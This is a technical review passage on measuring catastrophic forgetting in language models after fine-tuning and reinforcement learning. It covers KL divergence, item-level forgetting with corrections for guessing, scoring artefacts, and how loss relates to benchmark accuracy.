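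Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct label, while supervised fine-tuning used arbitrary choices among the correct labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Each method had about 500 runs, counting checkpoints saved partway through training. When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against forward KL on the digits, all the methods fell on one curve, and a quadratic fit had an $R^2$ of 0.96. The $R^2$ was 0.93 for reverse KL, between 0.34 and 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved, and about 0.5 for changes in the network's internal activations. In the language models, forward KL had an $R^2$ of 0.71. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

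A correlation doesn't show that the distance matters in itself, so they also built "oracle" labels. These are always correct but stay as close as possible to the original network's predictions. To make them, one keeps the original probabilities of the correct labels in the same proportions and removes the wrong labels. Suppose that for a picture of a 4 the original network gives 0.15 to each of the five even digits and 0.05 to each odd one. The oracle gives 0.2 to each even digit, which puts it $-\ln 0.75$, or 0.29 nats, from the original. Labeling every even digit 0 is just as correct but lies $-\ln 0.15$, or 1.90 nats, away. (These figures are reverse KL, since forward KL becomes infinite when a probability reaches zero.)

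Supervised fine-tuning on the oracle labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did. This is the strongest evidence in the paper because the experiment changed the distance directly, and forgetting changed with it. The result also suggests reinforcement learning protects against forgetting only by keeping the model close to where it started. In a related test, a network trained on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned teacher forgot about as little as the teacher did.

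Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers it has just written. Answers that the original model would almost never give rarely come up, so training rarely reinforces them. The researchers prove that in a simplified setting this process ends at the model closest to the original in KL divergence among those that solve the task perfectly, though the proof needs assumptions that neural networks don't generally satisfy. In experiments with chemistry questions, models trained with two on-policy methods stayed closer to the original than models trained with two methods that used fixed answers. Whether a method also learned from wrong answers made little difference.

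No one has yet explained why a larger shift on the new task should damage performance on old ones, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the shift is also necessary to learn the new task. In the digit example, any network that always labels odd and even correctly must be at least 0.29 nats from the original by reverse KL. A model that starts out worse at the new task has to move further, even if nothing else about it changes.

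### Weaker correlations in other experiments

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, and they also attribute this to on-policy data. They are less sure about KL divergence. Across two models, three new tasks and three training methods, the correlation between forward KL on the new task and the average drop on other tasks was 0.52, an $R^2$ of only 0.27.

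In their results, reinforcement learning had the smallest KL divergence and the least forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. The other two methods were both supervised fine-tuning, one on answers from a larger model and the other on correct answers that the original model had written before training began. In four of the six comparisons between these two, the model with the larger KL divergence had forgotten less. KL divergence therefore separated reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning but was no use for ranking the supervised runs.

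Comparisons between tasks were even less reliable. After reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles, a Llama model was 70.6 nats from the original but had lost no accuracy on other tasks. A Qwen model trained on its own answers to exam questions was only 3.0 nats away but had lost 14 points. These KL values are presumably totals over whole answers, so a task with long answers will produce large values whatever happens to the model's other abilities.

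Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the idea on models that were learning new facts from documents. One corpus, KUP, consists of 5,000 invented news passages, and the other, BioASQ, of 3,226 biomedical documents. They measured KL per token on the training documents and correlated it with the drop on two benchmarks, IFEval and a set of hard mathematics problems:

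| Model | Corpus | Correlation with drop on IFEval | Correlation with drop on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | KUP | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | KUP | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

On the news passages, models that had moved further from the original model's predictions had forgotten somewhat more, but on the biomedical documents they had often forgotten less. Padmanabhan and colleagues say that this challenges *RL's Razor*, but they also point out that each correlation is based on six points. With so few points, a correlation of 0.54 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.94, so the positive results are compatible with a strong positive relationship. The negative results are harder to reconcile with one, since the interval for −0.55 ends at about 0.5. One possible reason for them is that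 BioASQ generally caused less forgetting, which leaves less for any measure to predict. Another is that the models mainly lost skills acquired late in training, so the direction in which a model moves may matter more than the distance.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct conflict. Rojas Nunez and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5 3B model as Shenfeld and colleagues on science questions and tested it on the same six benchmarks. The model trained with reinforcement learning moved further from the original in KL than the supervised one, yet kept more of its earlier abilities.

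Rojas Nunez and colleagues base their explanation on circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a task. They looked for the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that the model needed to answer chemistry questions, and found 297 in the original model's circuit. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept about 68% of these heads, and the model trained with supervised fine-tuning kept 52%. They suggest that reinforcement learning can change a model's outputs while preserving most of its computation, and that supervised fine-tuning can do the reverse.

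This is an interesting idea, but the evidence for it is thin. The circuits are for chemistry, which was the new task, so their survival is little direct evidence about the old tasks. The study covers one model and reports no KL values. Unlike *RL's Razor*, it starts reinforcement learning from the supervised model instead of the original, and it defines KL on the old tasks instead of the new one. Defining KL on the old tasks makes the result more striking if it holds up, because the model's predictions would have changed more on the same tasks where it did better.

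Penalizing KL to prevent forgetting also gives mixed results. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on financial and science questions with a penalty on reverse KL. A weak penalty left forgetting essentially unchanged, and a stronger one could reduce learning without restoring the old abilities. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that a penalty nearly eliminated forgetting in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the news passages, but helped much less in a 7-billion-parameter one. When Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from their reinforcement learning, in most settings the model forgot no more than it had with the penalty.

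These results show that adding KL to the training objective is not a dependable way to get the benefit that Shenfeld and colleagues saw in the toy network. They don't necessarily contradict the oracle experiment. The oracle labels were close to the original network's predictions, so the network could learn them without changing its predictions much. A KL penalty leaves the training answers unchanged and discourages the network from moving toward them when they differ from its original predictions. The resulting compromise may be worse both at fitting the training answers and at staying close to the original predictions.

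### Why distance is not the same as harm

Even a perfect measurement of distance leaves out whether the new predictions are better or worse. Take a question with one right and one wrong answer, where the original model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6:

| | Original model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.23 |
| Forward KL from the original | 0 | 0.31 nats | 0.31 nats |
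| Cross-entropy on the right answer | 0.51 nats | 0.11 nats | 1.47 nats |

Model A has improved and Model B now usually gets the question wrong, but their predictions are equally far from the original model's. Kalajdzievski's measure ignores the true answer by design, so it misses this difference, which is easy to see in the ordinary loss.

A model's predictions can also move far from the original model's without the model getting better or worse. If it used to write "The answer is 7" and now writes "7, because" followed by its working, the KL divergence over the whole response could be very large even though the model still answers 7.

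A small distance is more informative. *TMS* (2026) gives a proof that KL divergence limits how much a score can change. If every answer to a prompt $x$ gets a score between 0 and 1, then

$$\bigl|\text{change in average score}\bigr|\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot|x)\bigr)}\Bigr]$$

The standard inequality behind the proof allows a limit half as large, $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$, and holds for KL in either direction. This limit is 0.39 for the two models above. Model A gained 0.30 and Model B lost 0.37, so Model B's loss was close to the maximum possible at its distance.

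In practice the limit is often too loose to use. It applies to the KL divergence over a whole answer, and once that reaches 2 nats, even the tighter version allows the score to change by 1, which is the entire scale. A 200-token answer reaches 2 nats at 0.01 nats per token. The limit also holds only when the KL is measured on the test's own prompts. *RL's Razor* measures the shift on the new task, and a small shift there does not limit how much the score can change on any other task.

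*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) shows that two training methods can shift a model's predictions by similar amounts on the new task but by different amounts on other tasks. It compares a standard form of reinforcement learning with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favor those that raise the score. After training on chemistry, the KL divergence from the original model on chemistry was 1.31 nats for reinforcement learning and 1.42 for evolution strategies. But evolution strategies spread the change broadly across other tasks, while reinforcement learning concentrated it on chemistry. Measuring KL only on chemistry would show little difference between the two methods.

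A single distance can't measure the loss of several abilities. In Kalajdzievski's experiments, the model trained on news articles lost far more accuracy on multiple-choice science questions than the one trained on OpenOrca, but the OpenOrca model lost more of its ability to refuse harmful requests. The original Llama 2 refused 32 out of 50, the news model 24 and the OpenOrca model 16. Which model forgot more therefore depends on the ability tested, while a distance measured on Wikipedia text can rank them in only one order.

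## Forgetting as lost accuracy on tasks

Task forgetting is the drop in a model's accuracy, after further training, on tasks it could do before. Researchers judge surrogate losses against this drop, so a noisy or badly scored test can make a good surrogate look useless.

### Average accuracy

The simplest measure is an average drop. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained models on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying text and composing headlines, and tested their general abilities after each one. For each test they calculated

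$$FG=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\frac{R_0-R_m}{R_0}\times 100\%$$

where $R_0$ is the original model's accuracy and $R_m$ is its accuracy after the $m$-th of $N$ writing tasks. They then averaged FG over related tests. On MMLU, the set of exam questions from many subjects, they found:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after all five tasks | FG |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 1.1 billion parameters | 27.19% | 23.84% | 9.54% |
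| BLOOMZ, 3 billion | 30.04% | 24.29% | 14.63% |
| BLOOMZ, 7.1 billion | 33.08% | 25.61% | 18.37% |
| mT0, 3.7 billion | 30.99% | 20.14% | 20.15% |

Luo and colleagues concluded that forgetting gets worse as models grow from 1 to 7 billion parameters, the opposite of what Bethune and colleagues found with the loss. This may be because all three BLOOMZ models ended near chance, as Luo and colleagues themselves suggest. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. The smallest BLOOMZ started only two points above that, so it had little accuracy to lose. The largest started 8.1 points above chance and lost 7.5 of them, or more than 90%, which its FG of 18% understates.

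The mT0 model's final accuracy was well below chance, which lost knowledge alone can't explain. It may have tended to choose one letter, in which case its score would depend on how often that letter is correct.

Researchers still use averages. *InstructReplay* (2026) defines forgetting as the mean drop in accuracy across five benchmarks, counting any gain on a benchmark as zero. Thede and colleagues treat improvements in the loss the same way. Because gains count as zero, random noise can only add to the measured forgetting. Gains on some examples still cancel drops on others within each benchmark.

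### Counting questions

Harmon and colleagues object to averages because facts are not interchangeable: remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They sort the questions by whether the model answered correctly before and after further training:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | Retention | Forgetting |
| **Wrong before** | Backward transfer | Non-acquisition |

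Item-level forgetting, $F$, is the share of all questions whose answers go from right to wrong, and backward transfer, $BT$, is the share whose answers go from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is $BT-F$, which is zero when the two are equal, even if both are large.

The formula for $F$ is older than its use on language models. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls the same quantity the "negative flip rate" and uses it to measure the errors introduced when a new model replaces an old one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the name for a slightly different quantity, the share of the old model's correct answers that become wrong. If the old model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and the new one gets four of those 40 wrong, the rate is 4% by the first definition and 10% by the second.

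Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, give a clear case of gains hiding losses. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. On average, 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 0.05 points. In another experiment they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to classify the stance of a text, at several learning rates:

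| Learning rate | Change in average accuracy on four other tasks (points) | Change on the worst of the four (points) | Previously correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 3.0% |
| 0.000001 | −2.0 | −9.6 | 10.4% |
| 0.000003 | −3.0 | −19.6 | 17.8% |
| 0.00001 | −28.0 | −63.2 | 67.1% |

In the third row, the average drops by three points, although the model lost more than a sixth of its correct answers.

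It is also possible to make too much of changed answers. The fall from 54.1% to 52.0% that Kalajdzievski reports came after fine-tuning on 6,400 OpenOrca examples, in a test on the harder part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In that test, 32.8% of the answers changed. Kalajdzievski describes this as succeeding or failing on a different 32.8% of the questions, which can't be quite right, because some changes are from one wrong answer to another. Let $w$ be the share of those. Then

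$$F-BT=2.1\%\qquad\qquad F+BT+w=32.8\%$$

Adding the two equations gives $2F+w=34.9\%$, so $F$ is at most about 17.5%, and it reaches that only if no wrong answer changed to another wrong one. $F$ could also be as low as 2.1%. To determine where it lies in this range, we would need the results for each question, not just the published figures.

### Correcting for guesses

Some measured forgetting is due to chance, because a model may guess correctly before further training and incorrectly after it without having known the answer either time. If a model guesses at random on yes-or-no questions both times, about 25% of the questions will count as forgotten.

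Harmon and colleagues subtract the flips they expect from guessing. They assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options, and that guesses before and after further training are independent. Every wrong answer is then an unlucky guess, and for every $k-1$ unlucky guesses there should be one lucky one. At accuracy $a$, lucky guesses therefore make up $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of all questions. The correction is

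$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})\qquad\qquad F_{\text{true}}=\max(F-F_{\text{chance}},\,0)$$

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and no question goes from wrong to right. Raw forgetting is 10 points. Lucky guesses made up $20/3$, or 6.7%, of the answers before, and 30% of the answers are wrong afterward, so chance accounts for $6.7\%\times0.30=2$ points. The paper's formula therefore gives 8 points of forgetting, although its text gives about 6 for this example. The adjustment also subtracts the same 2 points from backward transfer.

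The correction looks too small, even on its own assumptions. It multiplies the share of lucky guesses by the error rate over all questions, but a new guess on one of those questions is wrong 75% of the time. The correction is the right size only when the model guesses on every question. If a model with 80% accuracy is tested twice with no training in between, it answers 73.3% of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses on the other 26.7%. A quarter of those guesses are right the first time, and three-quarters of those are wrong the second time, so 5% of the questions go from right to wrong. The formula removes 1.3 points, which leaves 3.7 points of "forgetting" in a model that hasn't changed.

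Real guesses are less random than this. In Kalajdzievski's test, a model with 54.1% accuracy on four-option questions would get 38.8% of the questions right without guessing and guess on the other 61.2%. If it guessed afresh after fine-tuning, guessing alone would have changed about 46% of all its answers, but only 32.8% changed. So the model must have repeated many of its guesses, and the changed answers don't by themselves show that it forgot anything.

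Models probably don't guess evenly among the options either. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) finds that reordering the options changes a model's answer mostly on questions where the model gives its top two options similar probabilities. A model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time. At 80% accuracy, 20% of its answers would then be lucky guesses, three times the formula's estimate. Repeated guesses make the correction too large and narrowed choices make it too small, so it's hard to tell whether it is too large or too small overall.

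The same assumptions give a ceiling for forgetting, because a model can't forget more than it knew:

$$F_{\max}=\frac{k\,a_{\text{pre}}-1}{k-1}$$

The corresponding ceiling for backward transfer uses the accuracy after training. Ceilings are useful for comparing subjects. After instruction tuning, Qwen's 3-billion-parameter coding model lost 15.1 points on language tasks and 13.9 on liberal arts. These losses are similar in points, but the ceilings were 36.4 and 59.2, so the model lost about 41% of the maximum possible on language tasks and 23% on liberal arts.

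### Forgetting at each stage of training

Harmon and colleagues applied this to almost 30 combinations of model and training, and compared each model with the version it had started from. They used 12 public benchmarks, which divide into nearly 100 subjects. The models reasoned step by step and then gave a letter. These are the corrected totals for some of the models with 7 billion parameters, in percentage points:

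| Further training | Resulting model | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training on code | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Continued pre-training on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Reasoning training, from a base model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 8.7 | 14.3 |
| Reasoning training, from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
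| The same, with much more data | OpenThinker3 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| The same, on code | Nemotron Code Reasoning | 17.7 | 6.7 |

Continued pre-training caused low to moderate forgetting and little improvement elsewhere. Instruction tuning and reasoning training from a base model produced more improvement, especially in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-Instruct gained 19.0 points and lost 4.2. When instruction-tuned models were trained further on large reasoning datasets, no single factor explained the results, though broad data seemed to cause less forgetting than narrow data. Harmon and colleagues conclude that common training pipelines cause far less forgetting than research on continual learning suggests.

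They also report that larger models forget less. That holds for instruction tuning of the general Qwen2.5 models, where forgetting falls from 8.5 points at 3 billion parameters to 6.7 at 32 billion. Continued pre-training on code shows no clear trend across four model sizes, with totals of 6.8, 7.6, 8.0 and 6.4 from smallest to largest.

The largest losses from instruction tuning were often in "culture", at 16.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 25.3 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. This category has only two tasks, on sports and movie recommendations, which is too few to conclude that instruction tuning damages cultural knowledge in general.

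Five of the seven rows in the table show between 7.6 and 8.7 points of forgetting, despite very different training. Guessing that the correction doesn't remove may be part of the reason. These models knew roughly 50% to 60% of the answers at the start. With four options and independent guesses, a model that knows 60% would show 4.5 points of corrected forgetting between two runs without any training. The real figure is probably lower, since models repeat their guesses. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, showed 1.3 points of forgetting and 1.4 of backward transfer. Harmon and colleagues think further training had barely changed it, but it was also a much stronger model, so it had less to guess.

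### Wrong answers from models that may still know

A benchmark program usually checks for an answer in a particular place and marks the response wrong if it isn't there. After training on code, some models stopped putting it there. Harmon and colleagues describe coding models that answer a question about a US president and then continue with code, often with answers embedded in it. Other models gave the number instead of the letter when the options were numbers. The Nemotron models in the last row of the table often put their answers inside Python code, so some of their 17.7 points may not reflect lost knowledge.

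The prompt greatly affects how much forgetting is measured. Harmon and colleagues found apparently large forgetting in the coding models when they used the chat-style prompt that they used for instruction-tuned models, but much less when the prompt included a few worked examples to show the expected format.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found something similar when they fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. All 12 fine-tuned models seemed to have lost commonsense ability, by 3.0 points. When they asked the same 300 questions again and requested only a letter, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. That gain is about five answers, so it means little, but the loss had disappeared. Requesting only a letter did not work for logic questions, where the original model's accuracy fell to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing, presumably because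 it needed to write out its reasoning.

They also compared accuracy on all responses with accuracy on only those that ended with the requested answer line. For their Qwen model, the drops from the original were:

| | Mathematics | Commonsense | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned responses without the answer line | 18.2% | 22.9% | 46.3% |
| Drop in accuracy, all responses (points) | 9.6 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
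| Drop in accuracy, responses with the answer line (points) | 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Almost all of the loss in mathematics disappears in this comparison. The comparison may favor the fine-tuned model, which could have left out the answer line more often on questions that were hard for it. But it shows how much of an apparent loss can depend on one line of text.

A faulty scoring program can also distort measured accuracy. An early version of one such program took the last option mentioned in the response as the answer, so a model that gave the right letter and then explained why the others were wrong got no credit. On one test, this gave the fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points because it wrote less. Limits on response length can have a similar effect. Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English, so a model that starts reasoning in Greek reaches the same limit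 sooner.

Format failures can still cause harm. If a company's software reads the letter of the model's final answer, a model that no longer writes one has lost an ability the company needs. But that ability is different from knowing the answer, and a new prompt may be enough to restore it. Accuracy under one prompt can't distinguish lost formatting from lost knowledge, so finding out whether the knowledge is still in the weights takes other kinds of test.

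### What an accuracy figure has to report

An accuracy figure should come with the number of questions and, ideally, the result on each one before and after training. Per-question results reveal gains and losses that cancel in the average, and they make the comparison more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the gain in precision for HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 problems that Shenfeld and colleagues used as one of their six measures of forgetting. If only the averages are compared, two models with around 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing results problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

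Averaging helps because a model that samples its answers, as in Harmon and colleagues' tests, can give a different one each time. Published error bars often leave out some of the noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. As a simple check, it also compares two samples from the same model, where there is no real change to find. The equivalent for item-level forgetting is to run the original model twice and count the answers that go from right to wrong, which would measure the effect of guessing without assuming how models guess.

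Sampling can flip answers without training, and *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that irrelevant context in the prompt can too, even when average accuracy doesn't show the change. These flips are partly repeatable. The changes on each question correlate between random halves of the paper's data at 0.22 to 0.90, depending on the model and benchmark, so averaging over many runs of the same prompt won't remove them all.

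Training also adds noise to the scores. Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran the same fine-tuning three times, changing only the random seed, which affects the adapters' starting weights and the order of the data, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the method in single runs. They estimate that confirming the largest of those effects, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each method. This noise matters a great deal for claims that one training method forgets less than another, but not for measuring what one particular model has forgotten.

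The figure should also be reported with the score expected from guessing, the exact prompt and sampling settings, the rule for extracting answers, and the share of responses in which the rule found no answer. The prompt is the hardest of these to get right when the original model is a base model, since it may need worked examples to answer in the right format. Harmon and colleagues give such examples to base models but not to instruction-tuned ones, so their comparisons change both the prompt and the training. Using one prompt for both would remove that difference, but the base model might then fail for lack of instructions, and knowledge it already had would be wrongly attributed to further training.

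## Why loss and accuracy can move apart

A researcher who measures only a loss, and concludes from it that a model has kept its abilities, relies on four premises:

1. The held-out text contains what the tasks need.
2. A higher loss means lower accuracy on the tasks.
3. That relation is the same for every training method.
4. Nobody trained the model on the measured loss or used it to choose the model.

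If all four held, one could fit a curve from loss to accuracy once and read the accuracy of any further-trained model off it.

Most of the evidence on the first three comes from research on pre-training, where developers want to know whether a lower loss will bring better task scores. These studies mainly compare models that are improving. Applying their results to models that are getting worse is reasonable, but an extrapolation.

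### A few decisive tokens in a lot of text

Held-out text can contain a fact and still be a weak test of whether the model remembers it. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token passage depends on knowing who negotiated a treaty, and further training lowers the model's probability for the right name from 0.55 to 0.45. The loss at that token rises by $\ln(0.55/0.45)=0.20$ nats, but the average loss over the passage rises by only 0.0002 nats. If a quiz offers this name and one other, and the other name has the remaining probability, the model's answer changes from right to wrong.

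A model can forget many facts while its average loss barely changes. Suppose one token in every 1,000 depends on a rare fact, and the model forgets all of these facts, so the probability it assigns to each such token falls from 0.9 to 0.01. The loss on each of those tokens rises by 4.5 nats, but the average loss rises by only 0.0045 nats. That is less than half the rise that Yang measured over the last stage of OLMo-2 1B's pre-training. If the model also became half a percent better at predicting everything else, the average wouldn't change.

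In *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in GPT-2. They trained the model on about 13 billion tokens of the Pile and then on about 49 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a similar dataset. Perplexity on a sample of the Pile kept falling during the second stage, with hardly any sign of forgetting at the switch. The share of tokens for which the model's top prediction was correct also kept rising, after a slight fluctuation.

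They then picked out Pile passages about entities (such as named people and places) that were rarer in SlimPajama, and measured recall in two ways:

- For $M_{\text{ex}}$, the model reads the 32 tokens before the entity's name and writes 32 more. The score is the share of continuations that contain the name.
- For $M_{\text{in}}$, the model reads 32 tokens that end with the name and writes 32 more. The score is the share of tokens that match the original text, position by position.

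Both scores dropped clearly at the switch and recovered slowly. Perplexity on the same passages also worsened at the switch but then partly recovered, so choosing passages about entities was not enough to make perplexity track recall. Most tokens in these passages are ordinary words, which the model was getting better at predicting.

GPT-2 is a small model and was still learning the basics of English during the second stage, which probably explains much of the fall in perplexity. Recall was also very poor throughout. In a later experiment by Liao and colleagues, $M_{\text{ex}}$ was 0.5% after ordinary pre-training and only 1.4% after training directly on the test passages. A model that can recall the name but continues the passage differently scores zero. The study shows that average loss can improve while recall of facts gets worse, but it doesn't establish how common this is in a well-trained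 model.

*Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) correlates the perplexity of many models on individual tokens of ordinary text with the models' benchmark scores. For most tokens the relation is close to random, and only a small fraction correlate strongly with any benchmark. The paper's method keeps about the top 1%. Averaging over all tokens can still be useful, since many weak signals can add up to a fairly good one, but it makes a change in the few informative tokens easy to miss.

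Even in a single sentence, the decisive tokens don't always account for most of a difference in perplexity. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a key contrast, and calculates how much of the difference in perplexity comes from the tokens that carry that contrast. In one set of pairs, those tokens sometimes account for the entire difference, but in a set about stereotypes they account for up to half, and the full stop at the end of the sentence also contributes.

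Splitting the loss by source, as Thede and colleagues do, reduces the dilution, but one forgotten fact among thousands of web pages still has no visible effect on the web-page loss.

An answer-only loss removes almost all the dilution. The researcher gives the model a test question and calculates the loss on the correct answer alone, so the 0.20 nats in the treaty example stay 0.20 nats. But this method requires someone to supply questions and answers.

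Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SuperValid*, take an intermediate approach. A language model extracts the concepts behind existing benchmark questions, a search tool finds web text about them, and a language model rewrites that text into explanations, questions and worked solutions. This produced about 86,000 passages in six domains, including knowledge, basic mathematics and code generation. Across open models from many developers, the loss on each domain's passages predicts the average score on that domain's benchmarks with a mean squared error of 0.0015, or a typical error of about 4 percentage points. That works well for ranking models that range from weak to very strong, but many cases of forgetting lower scores by 4 points or less.

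### From a probability to a right answer

Even if the loss covers exactly the right material, accuracy depends on which option comes out on top, and a loss doesn't. Suppose the probability of a right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6. This adds 0.41 nats, twice as much as in the treaty example, but the answer stays the same because no other option can have more than 0.4. Three more cases show how loose the connection can be for a single question with four options:

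| Probability of the right option | Highest probability among the wrong options | Change in loss on the right option | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 → 0.60 | 0.05 → 0.20 | +0.41 nats | Stays right |
| 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.20 → 0.50 | 0 | Right → wrong |
| 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.20 → 0.50 | −0.12 nats | Right → wrong |
| 0.30 → 0.40 | 0.50 → 0.30 | −0.29 nats | Wrong → right |

In the third row the loss on the right answer has improved, and the model now gets the question wrong.

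Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much information goes missing at each step from loss to accuracy, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they correlated three scores with training compute. The first was the log-probability of the correct answer, the second was that answer's probability divided by the total for all the listed options, and the third was whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

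On the harder part of the ARC science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. When that answer's probability was divided by the total for the listed options, only about 40% did, and marking answers right or wrong weakened the correlations further. Dividing weakens them this much because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong options, which also change with training and can vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability on the right answer.

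Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over a long test. Moving probability from one wrong option to another affects accuracy only if one of them is nearly as probable as the right answer, so the effects needn't balance. The average probability of wrong options across a test also gives little information about whether a particular one will be the most probable answer to a particular question.

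A model can even systematically prefer a wrong option while its general loss improves. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows Pythia 160M, a small open model with published checkpoints, on indirect object identification. In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model has to prefer "Mary" to "John". Between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of pre-training, the loss on a fixed sample of Pile text fell at every checkpoint, from 3.73 to 2.68 nats. Over the same period, accuracy dropped below the 50% expected from guessing and then recovered. As the title suggests, the model apparently learns to copy names from earlier in the sentence before it learns to suppress the wrong one.

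How closely accuracy follows loss also depends on how the benchmark scores an answer. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) reports these correlations between perplexity and accuracy:

| Benchmark | What the program compares | Strength of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Whole endings of a scene | 0.77 |
| PIQA | Whole solutions to a practical problem | 0.75 |
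| ARC, harder part | Whole answers | 0.62 |
| WinoGrande | Whole sentences, filtered | 0.45 |
| BoolQ | A single token | 0.20 |

On HellaSwag and PIQA, the model's answer is the option whose text it gives the highest probability. Accuracy is calculated from almost the same quantity as perplexity, so a strong correlation between the two isn't surprising. WinoGrande excludes questions that a model could answer from surface word statistics, which weakens the link. A high correlation on HellaSwag is therefore poor evidence that loss also predicts performance on tasks that are less like predicting text.

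Across a wider range of tasks, the relation between loss and performance is often irregular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of pre-training. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse, went up and down, was too noisy to describe, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

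Some of these irregularities come from comparing models whose losses are too similar. Accuracy on BoolQ seemed unrelated to loss in one set of models, but a trend appeared in another set that covered a wider range of losses. This is a problem for studies of forgetting, where loss often rises by only a few hundredths or tenths of a nat. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares eight models of 150 million parameters, seven of which trained on altered copies of their text as well as the original. All seven had lower loss and higher average accuracy than the model trained only on the original text, but the model with the lowest loss came second in accuracy. A difference of 0.05 nats corresponded to only 1 or 2 percentage points of accuracy, which noise in individual benchmarks can easily hide at that model size.

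### Errors in long answers

When a model writes a long answer, a small rise in loss can in principle cause a large drop in accuracy. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, only one token is acceptable at each position, and the model has a 99.9% chance of writing that token if all earlier tokens are correct. The whole solution is then correct 82% of the time ($0.999^{200}$). If the chance per token falls to 99.5%, the whole solution is correct only 37% of the time, although the loss has risen by 0.004 nats per token.

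A rise of $\Delta L$ nats per token multiplies the probability of one exact answer of $n$ tokens by $e^{-n\,\Delta L}$. For 200 tokens and a rise of 0.05 nats, the factor is about 1/22,000. Yang found a rise of 0.05 nats when Qwen2.5 7B learned to follow instructions, and that model can obviously still write correct answers. Most of the rise in a real model presumably comes from wording that doesn't affect correctness, and models can also correct their own mistakes. So the formula describes the worst case, in which all of the extra loss falls on tokens that decide the answer, and we can't tell from the average loss how close a model is to that case.

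### What the loss can still guarantee

There is a firm link between loss and accuracy in one direction. If a model chooses the most probable option, it can only be wrong when the right one has a probability of at most one half. Every wrong answer therefore adds at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, to the answer-only loss, and

$$\text{share of wrong answers}\;\le\;\frac{\text{average answer-only loss}}{0.69}$$

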